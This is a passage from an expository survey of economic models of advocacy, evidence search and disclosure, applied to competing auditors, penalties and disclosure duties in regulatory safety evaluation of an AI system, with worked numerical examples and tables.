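*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) studies evaluators that work only for pay. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates and extends the model. In the restated version, the decision-maker can't observe how hard an evaluator works. It also can't write a contract that pays for evidence, because outsiders can verify a decision more easily than the information behind it. Pay therefore has to depend on the decision.

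Suppose the regulator can loosen the restrictions on an AI system, tighten them or leave them alone. There may be evidence for loosening and, separately, evidence for tightening. If the regulator sees evidence for only one of these changes, it makes that change. If it sees evidence for both or neither, it leaves the restrictions alone. Looking for either kind of evidence costs an auditor 1 and succeeds 40% of the time.

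A single neutral auditor that earns a bonus whenever the restrictions change has little reason to search for evidence on both sides. If it searches one side, the restrictions change 40% of the time. If it searches both, they change only when it finds evidence on exactly one side, which happens 48% of the time. The second search adds only 8 percentage points because the auditor gets no bonus if it finds evidence on both sides. That search costs the auditor 1, so the regulator has to offer a bonus of 12.5 to make it worthwhile, and then pays 6 on average for work that costs 2. If each search succeeded at least half the time, no bonus would be enough, because a second search would not make a change more likely.

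Now suppose the regulator hires two auditors and pays one only if the restrictions are loosened and the other only if they are tightened. Each has a 24% chance of earning its bonus, which happens when it finds evidence and the other doesn't. A bonus of about 4.17 covers the cost of searching, so the regulator pays 2 on average for both, a third of what it would pay the neutral auditor for the same evidence. The neutral auditor, if offered a bonus of 4.17, would look for evidence on only one side.

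This is the best-known argument that opposition increases search, but the rival doesn't motivate either auditor to search. A bonus of 2.5 would be enough to make an auditor search if it had no rival, because nothing could cancel its evidence. When a rival is also searching, the same evidence earns the bonus only 60% of the time. At a fixed bonus of 3, either auditor would search if it were alone, but neither would if it expected the other to search. Their efforts are still strategic substitutes. Total testing rises because the regulator can assign each auditor a side and set its pay to match. The regulator can't do either of these things when the auditors are hired by a company and its competitor.

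The example so far assumes that the auditors can't hide evidence. If they could, the neutral auditor would be easier to motivate but less useful. If it found evidence on both sides, it could show one kind and hide the other, so it would earn its bonus whenever it found anything, which would be 64% of the time. A bonus of 4.17 would then be enough to make it look on both sides, as long as the regulator still acted on the evidence it was shown. But in a quarter of the cases where the auditor showed evidence, it would be hiding other evidence that should have led the regulator to leave the restrictions alone.

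Beniers and colleagues point out that agents in their model look only for information they want to supply. A search for one kind of evidence can't turn up the other, so two opposed auditors in this model would have nothing to hide. A safety test, however, can come out either way, so opposed auditors who run one may get results they want to hide.

Opposed auditors also become more expensive when evidence can be found in stages. Suppose each auditor can search twice. Evidence for its side exists with probability 0.8, and each search finds existing evidence half the time. The first search succeeds 40% of the time, as before, but if it fails, the second succeeds only a third of the time. An auditor whose rival has already found something can at best cancel that evidence and keep the restrictions as they are, so it will keep searching only if the regulator pays for that outcome. The restrictions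 also stay as they are when neither auditor finds anything, so the regulator will sometimes reward an auditor for doing nothing. By Beniers and colleagues' formulas, the regulator has to pay each auditor 3 on average for work that costs 1.6.

Their remedy is to have the auditors take turns. Once the regulator knows what one auditor has found, it can offer the other a bonus for the decision that new evidence could still bring about. If each auditor does one round of search, neither earns more than its costs. The drawback is a longer process, or less search for each side in the time available. Many European governments draw up budgets this way, with spending ministries making the case for more money before the finance ministry looks for cuts.

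*Partisan Advocates*, a later extension of the model, finds that evaluators who already favor one side cost less to hire than impartial ones. It also covers contracts that pay for information as well as for decisions. Auditors who believe in their client's cause may therefore need a smaller bonus, but this again saves money for whoever hires them.

### A yes-or-no decision with replies

Because approval is a yes-or-no decision, having a rival can give one side a reason to search that it wouldn't otherwise have. Suppose the regulator initially believes there is a 40% chance that the system is safe and approves it only if that probability reaches 50%. Tests are 90% accurate, and the auditors must disclose every result.

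If nobody runs a test, the regulator refuses approval, which is what the competitor wants. The competitor's auditor therefore has no reason to test, since a fail would change nothing and a pass would win approval for the company. The company's auditor has a strong reason to test. The system will pass 42% of the time (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1), and a pass raises the regulator's belief to 0.86, so testing increases the chance of approval from 0 to 0.42. With a linear stake, an auditor that had to disclose everything wouldn't have tested.

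Suppose the competitor's auditor can run its own test after a pass. A system that has passed once fails the second test 21% of the time, and that failure returns the belief to 0.4, so the regulator refuses. The probability of a pass followed by a fail is 0.09, so the company's gain from testing falls from 0.42 to 0.33.

The competitor's auditor now runs a test 42% of the time, though it would run none if the company's auditor did nothing. Testing is now worth about a fifth less to the company's auditor. More testing by the company's auditor leads the competitor's auditor to test more, but the prospect of the competitor's test discourages the company's auditor from testing, so their choices are neither substitutes nor complements.

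Adding an opposed evaluator can increase or reduce total testing, depending on what the tests cost. Suppose approval is worth 1 to the company and refusal is worth 1 to the competitor. If a test costs each side 0.1, both are willing to test, and adding the competitor raises the average number of tests from 1 to 1.42. But if a test costs the company 0.35 and the competitor 0.1, the company would test only if it had no rival. With a rival, the regulator refuses the system without seeing any evidence, even though each side had an auditor available.

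Beniers and colleagues describe a similar pattern inside a firm, from work by the economists Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner. The firm is inclined to make more of its existing product, but its sales department wants a new one. The sales department looks for evidence first, and the production department looks for evidence against the new product only if sales has found some in favor. This order suits a decision-maker inclined to leave things as they are, because nobody spends money arguing against a proposal that would have failed anyway.

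The company's auditor might also respond to the competitor's fail, which returned the belief to its starting value of 0.4. At a cost of 0.1 per test, the company would test again from there. It would stop testing if that test failed, because the belief would fall to 0.07. The competitor would stop after a second pass in a row, when the belief would be 0.98. The table gives the average number of tests each side runs.

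| Who may test | Chance of approval | Company's tests | Competitor's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitor only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Company only | 0.42 | 1 | 0 |
| Company, then one reply from the competitor | 0.33 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Both, for as long as they like | 0.36 | 1.10 | 0.46 |

When the company's auditor and the competitor can keep replying to each other, the auditor runs slightly more tests than it would without a rival, because the competitor sometimes sends it back to the start. But the auditor is less willing to begin, and would run its first test only if a test cost less than 0.33, compared with 0.42 without a rival.

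### Evidence gathered over time

*The War of Information* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2012) analyzes a continuous version of this exchange. Two political parties with opposing interests pay to provide information to voters, who then choose a policy. Everyone can see the same noisy stream of information, so neither party can withhold anything. The contest ends when both parties stop paying.

At any moment, only the party that is behind pays. The party that is ahead would win if the contest ended now, and more evidence can't improve its chances on average. Each party decides how far behind it is willing to fall before it gives up. Pesendorfer (2006), in a preliminary draft of *The War of Information*, gives formulas for a single representative voter who starts undecided. Suppose party 1 gives up when the voter's belief that it has the better policy falls to (1 − a)/2, and party 2 gives up when that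 belief rises to (1 + b)/2. The numbers a and b measure persistence, from 0 for a party that gives up at once to 1 for a party that never does. The voter then chooses correctly with probability

1/2 + ab/(a + b).

For example, suppose the parties have equal costs, and party 1 gives up when the voter's belief falls to 0.20 and party 2 when it rises to 0.80. The voter then chooses correctly 80% of the time. If party 2's costs double, it gives up at 0.70, and party 1 responds by holding out until the belief falls to 0.17. Party 1 has more to gain from persisting because it needs less good news to make its opponent quit. The parties' efforts are therefore strategic substitutes, even though neither can hide anything. *Information Gatekeepers* reaches the same conclusion in a similar model, and a laboratory test broadly supports it.

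The published abstract reverses the effect of costs, apparently by mistake. In the working-paper version, Gul and Pesendorfer (2010), *The War of Information*, the party with lower costs provides more information and its opponent provides less. But a party willing to hold out longer doesn't necessarily do more testing. In the example, party 1 spends about 6% less on average after its opponent's costs double, because the contest usually ends sooner.

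The parties' efforts are substitutes here for a different reason than in Kartik and colleagues' model, where the effect depended on the regulator's suspicion of silence. Here nobody withholds evidence, and a party is discouraged from gathering more because it expects its opponent to respond by doing the same. Letting parties gather evidence over time is therefore not enough by itself to turn their efforts from substitutes into complements.

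For the voter, though, the parties' efforts are complements. If party 2 gives up at 0.55, the voter can't choose correctly more than 59% of the time, even if party 1 never gives up. The voter can therefore sometimes gain when the lower-cost party's costs rise, because its opponent then persists longer. The gain can be very small. If party 1's costs are a ninth of party 2's and the voter chooses correctly 72.5% of the time, doubling party 1's costs raises that figure to only about 73%. When the parties' costs are similar, raising either one makes the voter worse off.

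Pesendorfer also applies the model to courts, where the judge or jury can commit in advance to a standard of proof. The most informative standard favors the side with higher search costs enough that this side wins more often than its opponent. Because a side that starts behind has to pay for evidence to catch up, this standard shifts more of the cost to the side that can search more cheaply.

These results assume that neither side knows the truth at the start. A company may well know more about its system than anyone else, and its willingness to keep paying for tests is then evidence. In an equilibrium that Pesendorfer describes, a defendant that knows it isn't liable never gives up. A defendant that knows it is liable starts giving up at random once the jury's belief in its case falls to a certain level. It does so at a rate that exactly offsets any further bad news, so the jury's belief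 never falls below that level while the defendant keeps fighting.

The model may also have other equilibria if both sides can test at the same time and doing so produces evidence faster. This matters for auditors, who can usually run their tests in parallel.

### Evaluators with unequal costs

In Wong and Yang (2018), *Dynamic Expert Incentives*, one expert can lead another to search when it otherwise wouldn't. Both experts want the decision-maker's belief to be high, so their interests are aligned rather than opposed. They search over time, and the decision-maker can't see how hard they search. Any evidence they find is conclusive. They show it at once if it is good and hide it if it is bad, so the decision-maker becomes more pessimistic the longer they stay silent.

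When the experts have equal costs, neither searches more than it would alone, because each relies on the other to find good news. When their costs differ, an expert can search more than it would alone. In one numerical example, the belief starts at 0.9, and an expert searching at full effort makes one discovery per unit of time on average. An expert working alone always searches if full effort costs less than 0.09 and never does if it costs more than about 0.149. In between, it searches only if the decision-maker expects it to. One expert's cost is below 0.09 and the other's is 0.15, so the second would never search alone. When both are present, the first searches from the start and the second joins later.

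The expensive expert joins in because its colleague's silence lowers the decision-maker's belief. Its motive to search is roughly the chance that good news exists, multiplied by how far that news would raise the belief. The belief starts at 0.9, so this product is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. After the cheap expert has been silent for two units of time, the belief has fallen to about 0.55, and the product has risen to 0.55 × 0.45, or about 0.25. If the silence goes on much longer, good news becomes so unlikely that the expensive expert stops searching.

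This calculation applies to experts who keep bad discoveries to themselves. The motive is stronger if they share everything. The expensive expert then knows that its colleague isn't hiding bad news, so it remains 90% confident while the decision-maker loses confidence. Wong and Yang suggest that a decision-maker could use this by pairing a "novice" with a "veteran".

However, a more efficient novice isn't always better. In some cases the veteran is barely willing to search, and does so only if it expects little help from the novice. If the novice's costs fall enough to make it useful, the veteran stops searching. The novice then doesn't search either, because it would do so only after the veteran's silence had lowered the belief.

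Wong and Yang don't extend this result to opposed experts. They cite two models, one by Gul and Pesendorfer and one by Yang alone, in which opposed evaluators' efforts are substitutes. Neither model combines withholding evidence with repeated search, which is the case that matters here. Parties can't withhold evidence in Gul and Pesendorfer's model, and everyone searches only once in Yang's.

Their example can be adapted by making the cheap expert the company's auditor and the expensive expert the competitor's auditor, who shows bad news and hides good news. At the start there is a 10% chance that the system is unsafe, and proof of this would lower the regulator's belief by 0.9. The competitor's auditor has a motive equal to the product of these numbers, 0.09. After two units of silence from the company's auditor, the chance that the system is unsafe is 45%, and proof would lower the belief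 by 0.55. The motive is then about 0.25, the same as for an expert on the company's side.

Both figures of 0.25 are too high because they leave out what would happen later without the discovery. The lower-cost expert might have done the work for an expert on the company's side, and the belief might have kept falling without any action by the competitor's auditor. With these possibilities and the discounting of future payoffs included, the motive peaks at about 0.156 in both cases. That just covers a cost of 0.15, so the competitor's auditor would also search for a time, although never alone.

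The mechanism can therefore work between opposed evaluators, but only under fairly narrow conditions. The company's auditor must have search costs low enough to keep searching throughout, and the regulator must know that this auditor is searching. The regulator's initial belief that the system is safe must also be high, above about 0.8 in this example, so that silence from the company's auditor creates real doubt. If that belief starts at 0.5, the competitor's auditor has a motive to search of 0.25 when it is alone. The motive drops to about 0.15 as soon as a rival is searching, and falls further as the rival stays silent.

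## Whether adding an evaluator raises total testing and information

In the running example, adding a second auditor with opposed interests raises total testing from about 0.55 to 0.87, even though each auditor searches less than a single auditor would (about 0.43 instead of 0.55). More testing doesn't guarantee that the regulator is better informed.

The table adds the regulator's average squared error, where lower is better. The figures follow from Xu and Suen's equations, with the same test and search cost as before.

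| Arrangement | Search per auditor | Total testing | Regulator's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's auditor alone | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.189 |
| Two opposed auditors | 0.43 | 0.87 | 0.175 |
| Two opposed auditors, if neither had cut back | 0.55 | 1.11 | 0.152 |
| Two aligned auditors | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.173 |

Adding the competitor's auditor helps the regulator only slightly. Total testing rises by 57%, but the error falls by less than 8%. If both auditors had kept searching at 0.55, the error would have fallen by 0.037. It falls by only 0.014, so the reduction in search eliminates more than half of the possible benefit.

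The opposed pair searches 57% more than the lone auditor but spends only 23% more, about 0.094 between them compared with about 0.076. Each additional unit of search costs an auditor more than the last, so two auditors who each search moderately get more for their money than one who searches hard. This would be true of any two auditors, whatever their clients wanted.

The aligned pair does less testing than the opposed pair, yet leaves the regulator very slightly better informed. When two opposed auditors are both silent, their silences cancel out and the regulator's belief stays at 0.5. When two auditors working for the company are both silent, the regulator learns from their silence and the belief falls to about 0.30. In this example, the regulator benefits from having a second auditor, but gains nothing more from putting that auditor on the other side. Krishna and Morgan find that a second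 expert with the same bias never helps, but their experts both know the truth from the start, so the second one brings no new evidence.

### When one auditor is better than two

If better tools cut the cost of search from x²/4 to x²/5, a lone auditor searches enough to be certain of getting a result. The regulator can then infer a fail if the auditor reports nothing, so the regulator's error is 0.09, the lowest possible with a single 90% test. If the competitor's auditor also searches, each searches at only about 0.56. Total testing rises from 1 to 1.11, but the regulator's error rises from 0.09 to 0.15.

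Both auditors are silent 47% of the time, and the regulator's belief then remains at its starting value of 0.5. With only one auditor, the regulator's belief always ends up different from 0.5. Adding the rival makes each auditor search less and makes silence much less informative.

With a 90% test, the regulator does better with a lone auditor when the cost of search is between about 0.14x² and 0.22x². Above that range, a lone auditor finds too little for the regulator to learn much when it reports nothing, so a second report is worth having. Below that range, two auditors are again better because even opposed auditors will usually have results. In an example with a penalty for hiding evidence, Xu and Suen also find that two evaluators are better when the cost of search is very low or very high, and one is better in between.

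More accurate tests can increase one auditor's advantage over two. With a 99% accurate test and a search cost of x²/5, the regulator's error is about 0.01 with one auditor and about 0.10 with two opposed auditors. Xu and Suen prove that if search costs are low enough, one evaluator is better than two once the test is sufficiently accurate. A second result adds little to one that is nearly perfect, so the regulator loses more from the auditors' silence than it gains from seeing two results.

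Kartik and colleagues reach the same conclusion in their 2017 article, where search is costly and the decision-maker has to trade off the number of experts against how well informed each one is. An additional expert can harm the decision-maker whether it is like-minded or opposed, and even if it doesn't affect what the others choose to disclose. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026) find that an extra evaluator can also do harm when disclosing evidence is costly.

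Whether a second evaluator raises total testing depends on how readily evaluators cut back when another is added. If the cost of search rises so steeply that an auditor would do about the same amount either way, a second report adds information with almost no loss of testing by the first auditor. An auditor that has to follow a fixed procedure is close to this case, while a red team that decides each week whether to keep going can cut back much more easily.

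### A test at a fixed price

Some tests can't be scaled down. Suppose only one test is available, at a fixed price, so each auditor either buys it or doesn't search. The test produces a result 80% of the time, and results are still 90% accurate.

An auditor that buys the test finds a result it wants to show 40% of the time. If the company's auditor works alone and the regulator expects it to test, missing a pass leaves the regulator's belief at 0.23 instead of 0.9, so the test is worth 0.4 × 0.67, or about 0.27. If the competitor's auditor is also testing, its report partly corrects the regulator's mistake, raising the expected belief after a missed pass to 0.43. The test is then worth 0.4 × 0.47, or about 0.19.

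At a price of 0.23, a lone auditor is willing to test, but two opposed auditors won't both test. If one of them does, total testing is 0.8 and the regulator's error is 0.143, the same as without a rival. If both tested, the error would be 0.100. The rival may test instead of the company's auditor, which would give the regulator proof of danger rather than proof of safety but wouldn't increase total testing.

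Other outcomes are possible at that price, because the value of a test depends on what the regulator expects. If the regulator expects no test, it isn't suspicious of silence, and a test is worth only 0.16 to either auditor. If it expects a test from only one auditor, a test is worth only about 0.09 to the other. The table lists the outcomes in which nobody wants to change course and the regulator's expectations are correct, excluding those where an auditor decides at random.

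| Price of the test | A lone auditor | Two opposed auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.09 | Tests | Both test |
| 0.09 to 0.16 | Tests | One or both test |
| 0.16 to 0.19 | Tests or doesn't | None, one or both test |
| 0.19 to 0.27 | Tests or doesn't | None or one tests |
| Above 0.27 | Doesn't test | Neither tests |

The regulator can be sure that a rival will add to the testing only at prices below 0.09. Between 0.09 and 0.19, the result depends on expectations, and the regulator is more likely to get two tests if it is suspicious of silence from either side.

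### The case for competition

A good deal of economic theory supports the opposite view. As Gentzkow and Kamenica recount, Paul Milgrom and John Roberts pointed out in 1986 that a decision-maker learns everything if, whatever the truth is, somebody who can prove it wants it known. The company wants the regulator to know if the system is safe, and the competitor wants the regulator to know if it is unsafe, even if neither is public-spirited. But the argument holds only if both sides already have the evidence, and in the running example the auditor with a reason to disclose evidence often has none.

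Shin's 1998 model comes closer, because each evaluator has its own evidence and the two sets are independent. His finding that two opposed evaluators are better than a neutral one holds in the running example if everyone searches at 0.55. The regulator's error is then 0.152 with the opposed pair and 0.162 with the neutral evaluator. But Shin takes the amount of evidence as given. When the opposed evaluators can choose how hard to search, they cut back to 0.43 and the error rises to 0.175. The neutral evaluator is then better, provided it can somehow be kept searching at 0.55.

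In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica model evaluators who choose what to test, when every test is free and every result is public. They compare what the evaluators reveal as rivals with what they would reveal if they colluded to maximize their combined payoff. They prove that competition never produces a less informative outcome than collusion, whatever the rivals want, if and only if the available tests are "Blackwell-connected". Tests are Blackwell-connected if each evaluator, whatever the others reveal, can alone add enough information to reach any more informative outcome that the group could reach together.

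To prove the theorem, suppose the rivals revealed less than they would by colluding. Colluding gives them the highest combined payoff, so at least one of them must prefer the more informative result. If the condition holds, that evaluator can and would supply the missing information by itself, so the less informative result can't be an equilibrium. This doesn't prove that competition reveals more, because the two results may contain information about different questions and be impossible to rank.

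Two drug companies meet the condition if each can run as many independent trials as it likes on both drugs, but not if each can test only its own. The condition can also fail if the amount of testing is limited. Gentzkow and Kamenica describe two food companies, one of which sells genetically modified food. Doubts about safety hurt that company a lot and help its rival a little. Suppose each company can carry out one study of limited size. If they colluded, they would carry out both studies, because the first company gains more from clearer evidence than its rival loses. When they compete, only the first company does a study. It would pay its rival to do the other, but they have no way to make that deal.

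An evaluator that can reveal everything doesn't necessarily satisfy the condition either. For example, an evaluator that must run at least two trials or none can't raise the total from two trials to three, even though it could run a hundred.

Predicting the effect of adding an evaluator, unlike predicting the effect of preventing collusion, requires the further assumption that all evaluators can run exactly the same tests. Suppose one evaluator's first choice is no trials, another's is one trial, and both have two trials as their second choice. By themselves they can't settle on a total of two or fewer, because one of them would always gain by adding or dropping a trial. If a third evaluator that doesn't care about the result runs two trials, the others can't undo those trials and don't want to add to them. The total can then stay at two, which is less testing than there would be without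 the third evaluator.

Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that all evaluators act at once. If evaluators take turns, one may withhold information it would otherwise reveal because it expects the others to respond by revealing more.

*Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (Ravindran and Cui, 2022) studies rival evaluators whose gains and losses cancel out exactly. Tests are again free and public, and each evaluator can design any test whose errors are independent of the others'. The decision-maker then typically learns the whole truth, however many evaluators take part.

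A yes-or-no decision illustrates why. Suppose the regulator thinks a system is safe with probability 0.4 and approves it if that probability reaches 0.5. Working alone, the company's auditor could design a lenient test that passes every safe system and two-thirds of the unsafe ones. A pass would raise the regulator's belief to exactly 0.5, so the regulator would approve the 80% of systems that pass, half of them unsafe. A competitor's auditor with free tests would expose the unsafe ones, bringing approvals down to 40%. The competitor can't push approvals any lower, because the company can always prove that a safe system is safe. Any remaining doubt would help one side, and the other could remove it by testing further.

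This reasoning doesn't apply when the client's stake is linear, as it is in the running example, because neither side then cares how much the regulator learns from public results. Ravindran and Cui describe linear payoffs as a knife-edge case, in which the evaluators may not reveal the truth.

Their result can also fail if evaluators have only a few kinds of test, and competition may then reduce the information revealed. A version of it still holds if each side has just one kind of test but can repeat it as often as it likes.

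### Why the models disagree

Evaluators' ability to conceal results doesn't by itself stop competition from increasing information. In *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016), evaluators see their results privately and can withhold them, yet competition still tends to increase the information revealed, as it does in some models where results are public. The decision-maker in that paper, unlike the regulator in the running example, sees which tests each evaluator ran, so it can assume the worst about any result it isn't shown.

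The cost of search matters more, because adding a rival can do harm only when search costs enough that the auditors do less of it. If search were free in the running example, both auditors would be certain to have results, and neither could hide a bad one. The regulator's error would be 0.055 with two auditors and 0.09 with one, so adding a rival would clearly help.

Gentzkow and Kamenica's model can represent some costs by treating a very expensive test as unavailable, but this makes the theorem's condition harder to meet. If the company can afford fifty tests and its competitor can afford five, the competitor can't by itself raise the total to every level the two could reach together, so the theorem no longer guarantees that competition helps.

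The two groups of models therefore cover different cases. There are good theoretical reasons to hear both sides when evidence already exists, or when producing it takes little money or effort compared with what the clients stand to gain. An extra evaluator may help or hurt when evaluators must spend money or effort to get evidence and the decision-maker can't see how hard they look. Neither group of models supports a general rule that two opposed evaluators are better than one.

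### Duplication among aligned evaluators

Free-riding can reduce the benefit of a second evaluator when both are looking for the same thing, though it doesn't explain why opposed auditors search less. In a joint audit, for example, two accounting firms examine the same company's accounts for errors and sign one opinion. Suppose a firm that did no work would expect to lose 0.6 in penalties for missed errors, and that searching at level x costs x²/2. Working alone, it would search at level 0.6.

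In a joint audit, an audit firm escapes the penalty for a missed error if its partner catches it. If each firm would still lose the full 0.6 when both miss the error, each chooses a search effort of about 0.38. Total testing rises from 0.6 with one auditor to 0.75 with two, but the chance of catching the error barely changes, from 0.6 to 0.61. If the firms split the penalty and each would lose 0.3, each firm's effort falls to 0.23 and the chance of catching the error drops to 0.41, which is lower than with a single auditor.

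These figures are based on the assumption that the two firms miss errors independently of each other. If the weaker firm can find only errors that the stronger one would find anyway, the second search adds nothing.

A bug bounty, a reward for reporting a flaw, raises the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose a system has one flaw, the first person to report it gets 1, and a search costs 0.2 and finds the flaw 40% of the time. A lone searcher expects to win 0.4. With four searchers, each expects to win about 0.22, which still covers the cost. With five, each would expect about 0.18, which is less than the cost, so a fifth would rather stay out.

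Four searchers find the flaw 87% of the time, compared with 40% for one, although almost half of their discoveries are duplicates. Opening the program to a very large crowd can be worse than inviting four people. If members of the crowd can't coordinate, each has to decide at random whether to search. About four search on average, but the number can be much higher or close to zero. This variation lowers the chance of finding the flaw to about 80%, even though the average amount of testing is the same.

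### When decision-makers buy the evidence

The regulator in the running example gets its reports free. In many markets, people have to buy the evaluations they use, so the amount of information they receive also depends on demand. Michelucci and Miettinen (2026), in *Markets for (concealable) information*, study experts who sell what they know to decision-makers and may also want to influence them. The decision-makers want to make the right choice, but they differ in how strongly they lean toward one option.

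If a single expert serves the market and buyers' leanings are spread evenly, even a biased expert has no reason to filter its information. This is consistent with a linear stake, which evenly spread thresholds produce. If the leanings are bunched in the middle or at the extremes, filtering can help the expert win people over. An expert that needs a majority, rather than as much support as possible, may also give up some profit to win one.

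With two experts, the total information that decision-makers buy can rise and then fall, or fall and then rise, as their preferences change. Michelucci and Miettinen find that if the experts care only about profit and disclose truthfully, decision-makers in any equilibrium buy from both or from neither. Adding a second expert therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone will pay for a second opinion.

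## How disclosure duties change the answer

In the running example, the auditors have been free to hide results that hurt their clients. The regulator could require them to disclose their findings and punish any auditor it catches hiding one. It could also require them to register each test before running it, so that nobody can later deny it took place. Or it could require them to reveal how much they searched, for example by handing over logs and timesheets.

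These duties are meant to change what auditors disclose, but they also change how hard auditors search. When auditors can choose how hard to search and know they must disclose every finding, they don't search at all, and the regulator's average squared error is 0.25 with one auditor or two. The same duty would help the regulator if the amount of search were fixed. A lone auditor searching at 0.55 leaves an error of 0.189 when it hides its fails, and would leave 0.162 if it disclosed everything. For two opposed auditors who each search at 0.43, the error would fall from 0.175 to 0.135.

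### A penalty for hiding a finding

Few disclosure duties are enforced perfectly. Xu and Suen model imperfect enforcement as an expected penalty for hiding evidence, which may be a punishment, a loss of reputation or the auditor's own discomfort at being dishonest. They measure the penalty in the same units as the regulator's belief. For example, an expected penalty of 0.1 could be a one-in-five chance of getting caught, with a loss if caught that is as bad for the company as a 0.5 fall in that belief.

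Half of the results an auditor finds are fails, so a penalty of θ takes θ/2 off the gain from each extra unit of search. For a lone auditor that hides every fail, the gain becomes

(2g − 1) / (2(2 − x)) − θ/2.

With a penalty of 0.1, the lone auditor would cut its search from 0.55 to 0.45 if the regulator remained as suspicious of silence as before. But the regulator expects the cut and becomes less suspicious, so search falls further, settling at 0.40. The table gives the results for other penalties, calculated from Xu and Suen's equations with the usual 90% test and search cost of x²/4.

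| Expected penalty | Lone auditor's search | Regulator's error | Search by each of two opposed auditors | Regulator's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.189 | 0.43 | 0.175 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.210 | 0.32 | 0.195 |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.226 | 0.22 | 0.214 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.250 |

At penalties of 0.1 and 0.2, the auditors still hide every unfavorable result they find. The penalty leaves them worse off when they find one, and they can avoid it by not looking, so it discourages testing without making them more honest. At a penalty of 0.4, they have no reason to search, because the penalty equals the most an auditor could gain by hiding a fail, which is the difference between a belief of 0.5 and a belief of 0.1.

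Xu and Suen prove that a higher penalty reduces search by two opposed evaluators as well as by a lone one. In the table, the opposed pair leaves the regulator slightly better informed than the lone auditor at every penalty below 0.4. However, a lone auditor with no penalty is more useful than an opposed pair with a penalty of 0.1.

### When a higher penalty brings more hiding

A penalty can't increase hiding in the running example, because the auditors already hide everything unfavorable. When the search cost is lower, a lone auditor may disclose some or all of its fails, and a higher penalty can then make it hide more of them. The next table uses a search cost of 0.15x².

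| Expected penalty | Lone auditor's search | Share of fails it hides | Regulator's error | Search by each of two opposed auditors | Share of unfavorable results they hide | Regulator's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.00 | None | 0.090 | 0.58 | All | 0.147 |
| 0.15 | 0.83 | Two-thirds | 0.133 | 0.48 | All | 0.166 |
| 0.20 | 0.67 | All | 0.170 | 0.38 | All | 0.184 |

At a penalty of 0.10, the lone auditor searches until it is certain to have a result. The regulator would therefore take silence to mean a fail, so the auditor discloses its fails. At 0.15, the auditor searches less and has no result one time in six. The regulator then can't tell whether a silent auditor is hiding a fail or has no result, and the auditor hides two-thirds of its fails. At 0.20, it hides all of them.

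Xu and Suen prove that when a lone evaluator's search cost is quadratic (proportional to x²), raising the penalty never reduces the share of fails the evaluator hides and never leaves the decision-maker better informed.

The condition on cost is important because a penalty also makes hiding less attractive at any given level of search. This direct effect is stronger if the cost of search rises so steeply that the auditor would do about the same amount whatever the penalty. If a lone auditor in the running example had to search at 0.55, it would hide every fail at a penalty of 0.2, about half of them at 0.3 and none at 0.4. Penalties therefore suit audits that follow a prescribed procedure better than red teams that decide for themselves when to stop.

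In the table, adding an opposed rival can also increase hiding. At a penalty of 0.10, a lone auditor always has a result and never hides it. With a rival, each auditor searches at 0.58 and hides every unfavorable result, and the regulator's error rises from 0.090 to 0.147. Xu and Suen can't say in general whether a higher penalty makes two opposed evaluators hide more or less.

### Requiring every finding

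Kartik and colleagues point out in their 2026 paper that a duty to disclose everything amounts to an infinite penalty for hiding. In an early paper, *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) noted that such a duty can end testing by sellers who can choose whether to test their own product.

Suppose Grossman's apple seller can count its apples for almost nothing, and buyers can't see whether it has. If disclosure is voluntary, buyers assume that a seller with a blank label is hiding a low number, so the seller counts its apples and prints the number.

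If the law makes the seller print any number it knows, a blank label shows that the seller hasn't counted. Buyers then value the box at the average, 50 apples, and the seller has no reason to count.

Xu and Suen cite two later papers with similar results. In *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, Shavell (1994) found that when disclosure is voluntary, buyers and sellers do more to investigate what something is worth before trading it. In *Trials, Tricks and Transparency*, Dahm, González and Porteiro (2009) found that forcing drug companies to disclose their clinical trial results deters them from running trials.

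More investigation may not benefit everyone, because someone has to bear the search cost. In the running example, a duty to disclose everything would save the company its search cost of about 0.08, at the regulator's expense.

### Rivals whose search is fixed

The results so far don't show how a rival affects disclosure itself. Kartik and colleagues (2026) isolate this effect by giving each evaluator a fixed probability of having evidence. Nobody in their model chooses how hard to search, so their results are only about reporting.

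If neither disclosing nor concealing costs anything, each evaluator discloses exactly what it would disclose alone. It discloses or stays silent depending on which gives the decision-maker a more favorable belief before the rival's report arrives, because that belief will also be more favorable afterwards, whatever the rival reports. The decision-maker always gains from a second evaluator in this case, because it gets a second report and loses nothing from the first.

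If auditors are penalized for concealing evidence, having a rival makes each more likely to disclose, because it reduces the gain from hiding a result. Suppose each auditor in the running example had to search at 0.43. Without a rival, the company's auditor gains 0.29 by hiding a fail, because the regulator's belief is then 0.39 instead of 0.1. With an opposed rival, the auditor expects that belief to be only 0.35, so the gain falls to 0.25. If the second auditor were also on the company's side, the gain would be even smaller, at 0.23.

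At a penalty of 0.27, a lone auditor would hide every fail. With an opposed rival, it would hide only about 38% of its fails, and the rival would hide the same share of its passes. The more each auditor discloses, the less the other gains from hiding, so their disclosures are strategic complements. Kartik and colleagues prove that when concealment carries a penalty, the decision-maker always benefits from an additional evaluator.

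The same penalty of 0.27 has a very different effect when the auditors can choose how hard to search. A lone auditor would search at about 0.17, and two opposed auditors at about 0.14 each. With so little search, the regulator has little reason to be suspicious when an auditor reports nothing, and the auditors hide every unfavorable result they find. A rival still makes hiding less valuable, but hiding remains worth more than the penalty.

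### When disclosing is costly

When disclosing evidence is costly, rivals discourage each other from disclosing. Kartik and colleagues give an example in which each evaluator has a finding 80% of the time. Of these findings, 30% are conclusive, and the rest point in the right direction 70% of the time. Disclosing any finding costs 0.36.

Suppose the company's auditor has a weak pass, a finding that is right 70% of the time. Disclosing it raises the regulator's belief to 0.7, which is worth 0.34 after the cost. If the auditor is alone, staying silent leaves the belief at about 0.31, so the auditor discloses the weak pass.

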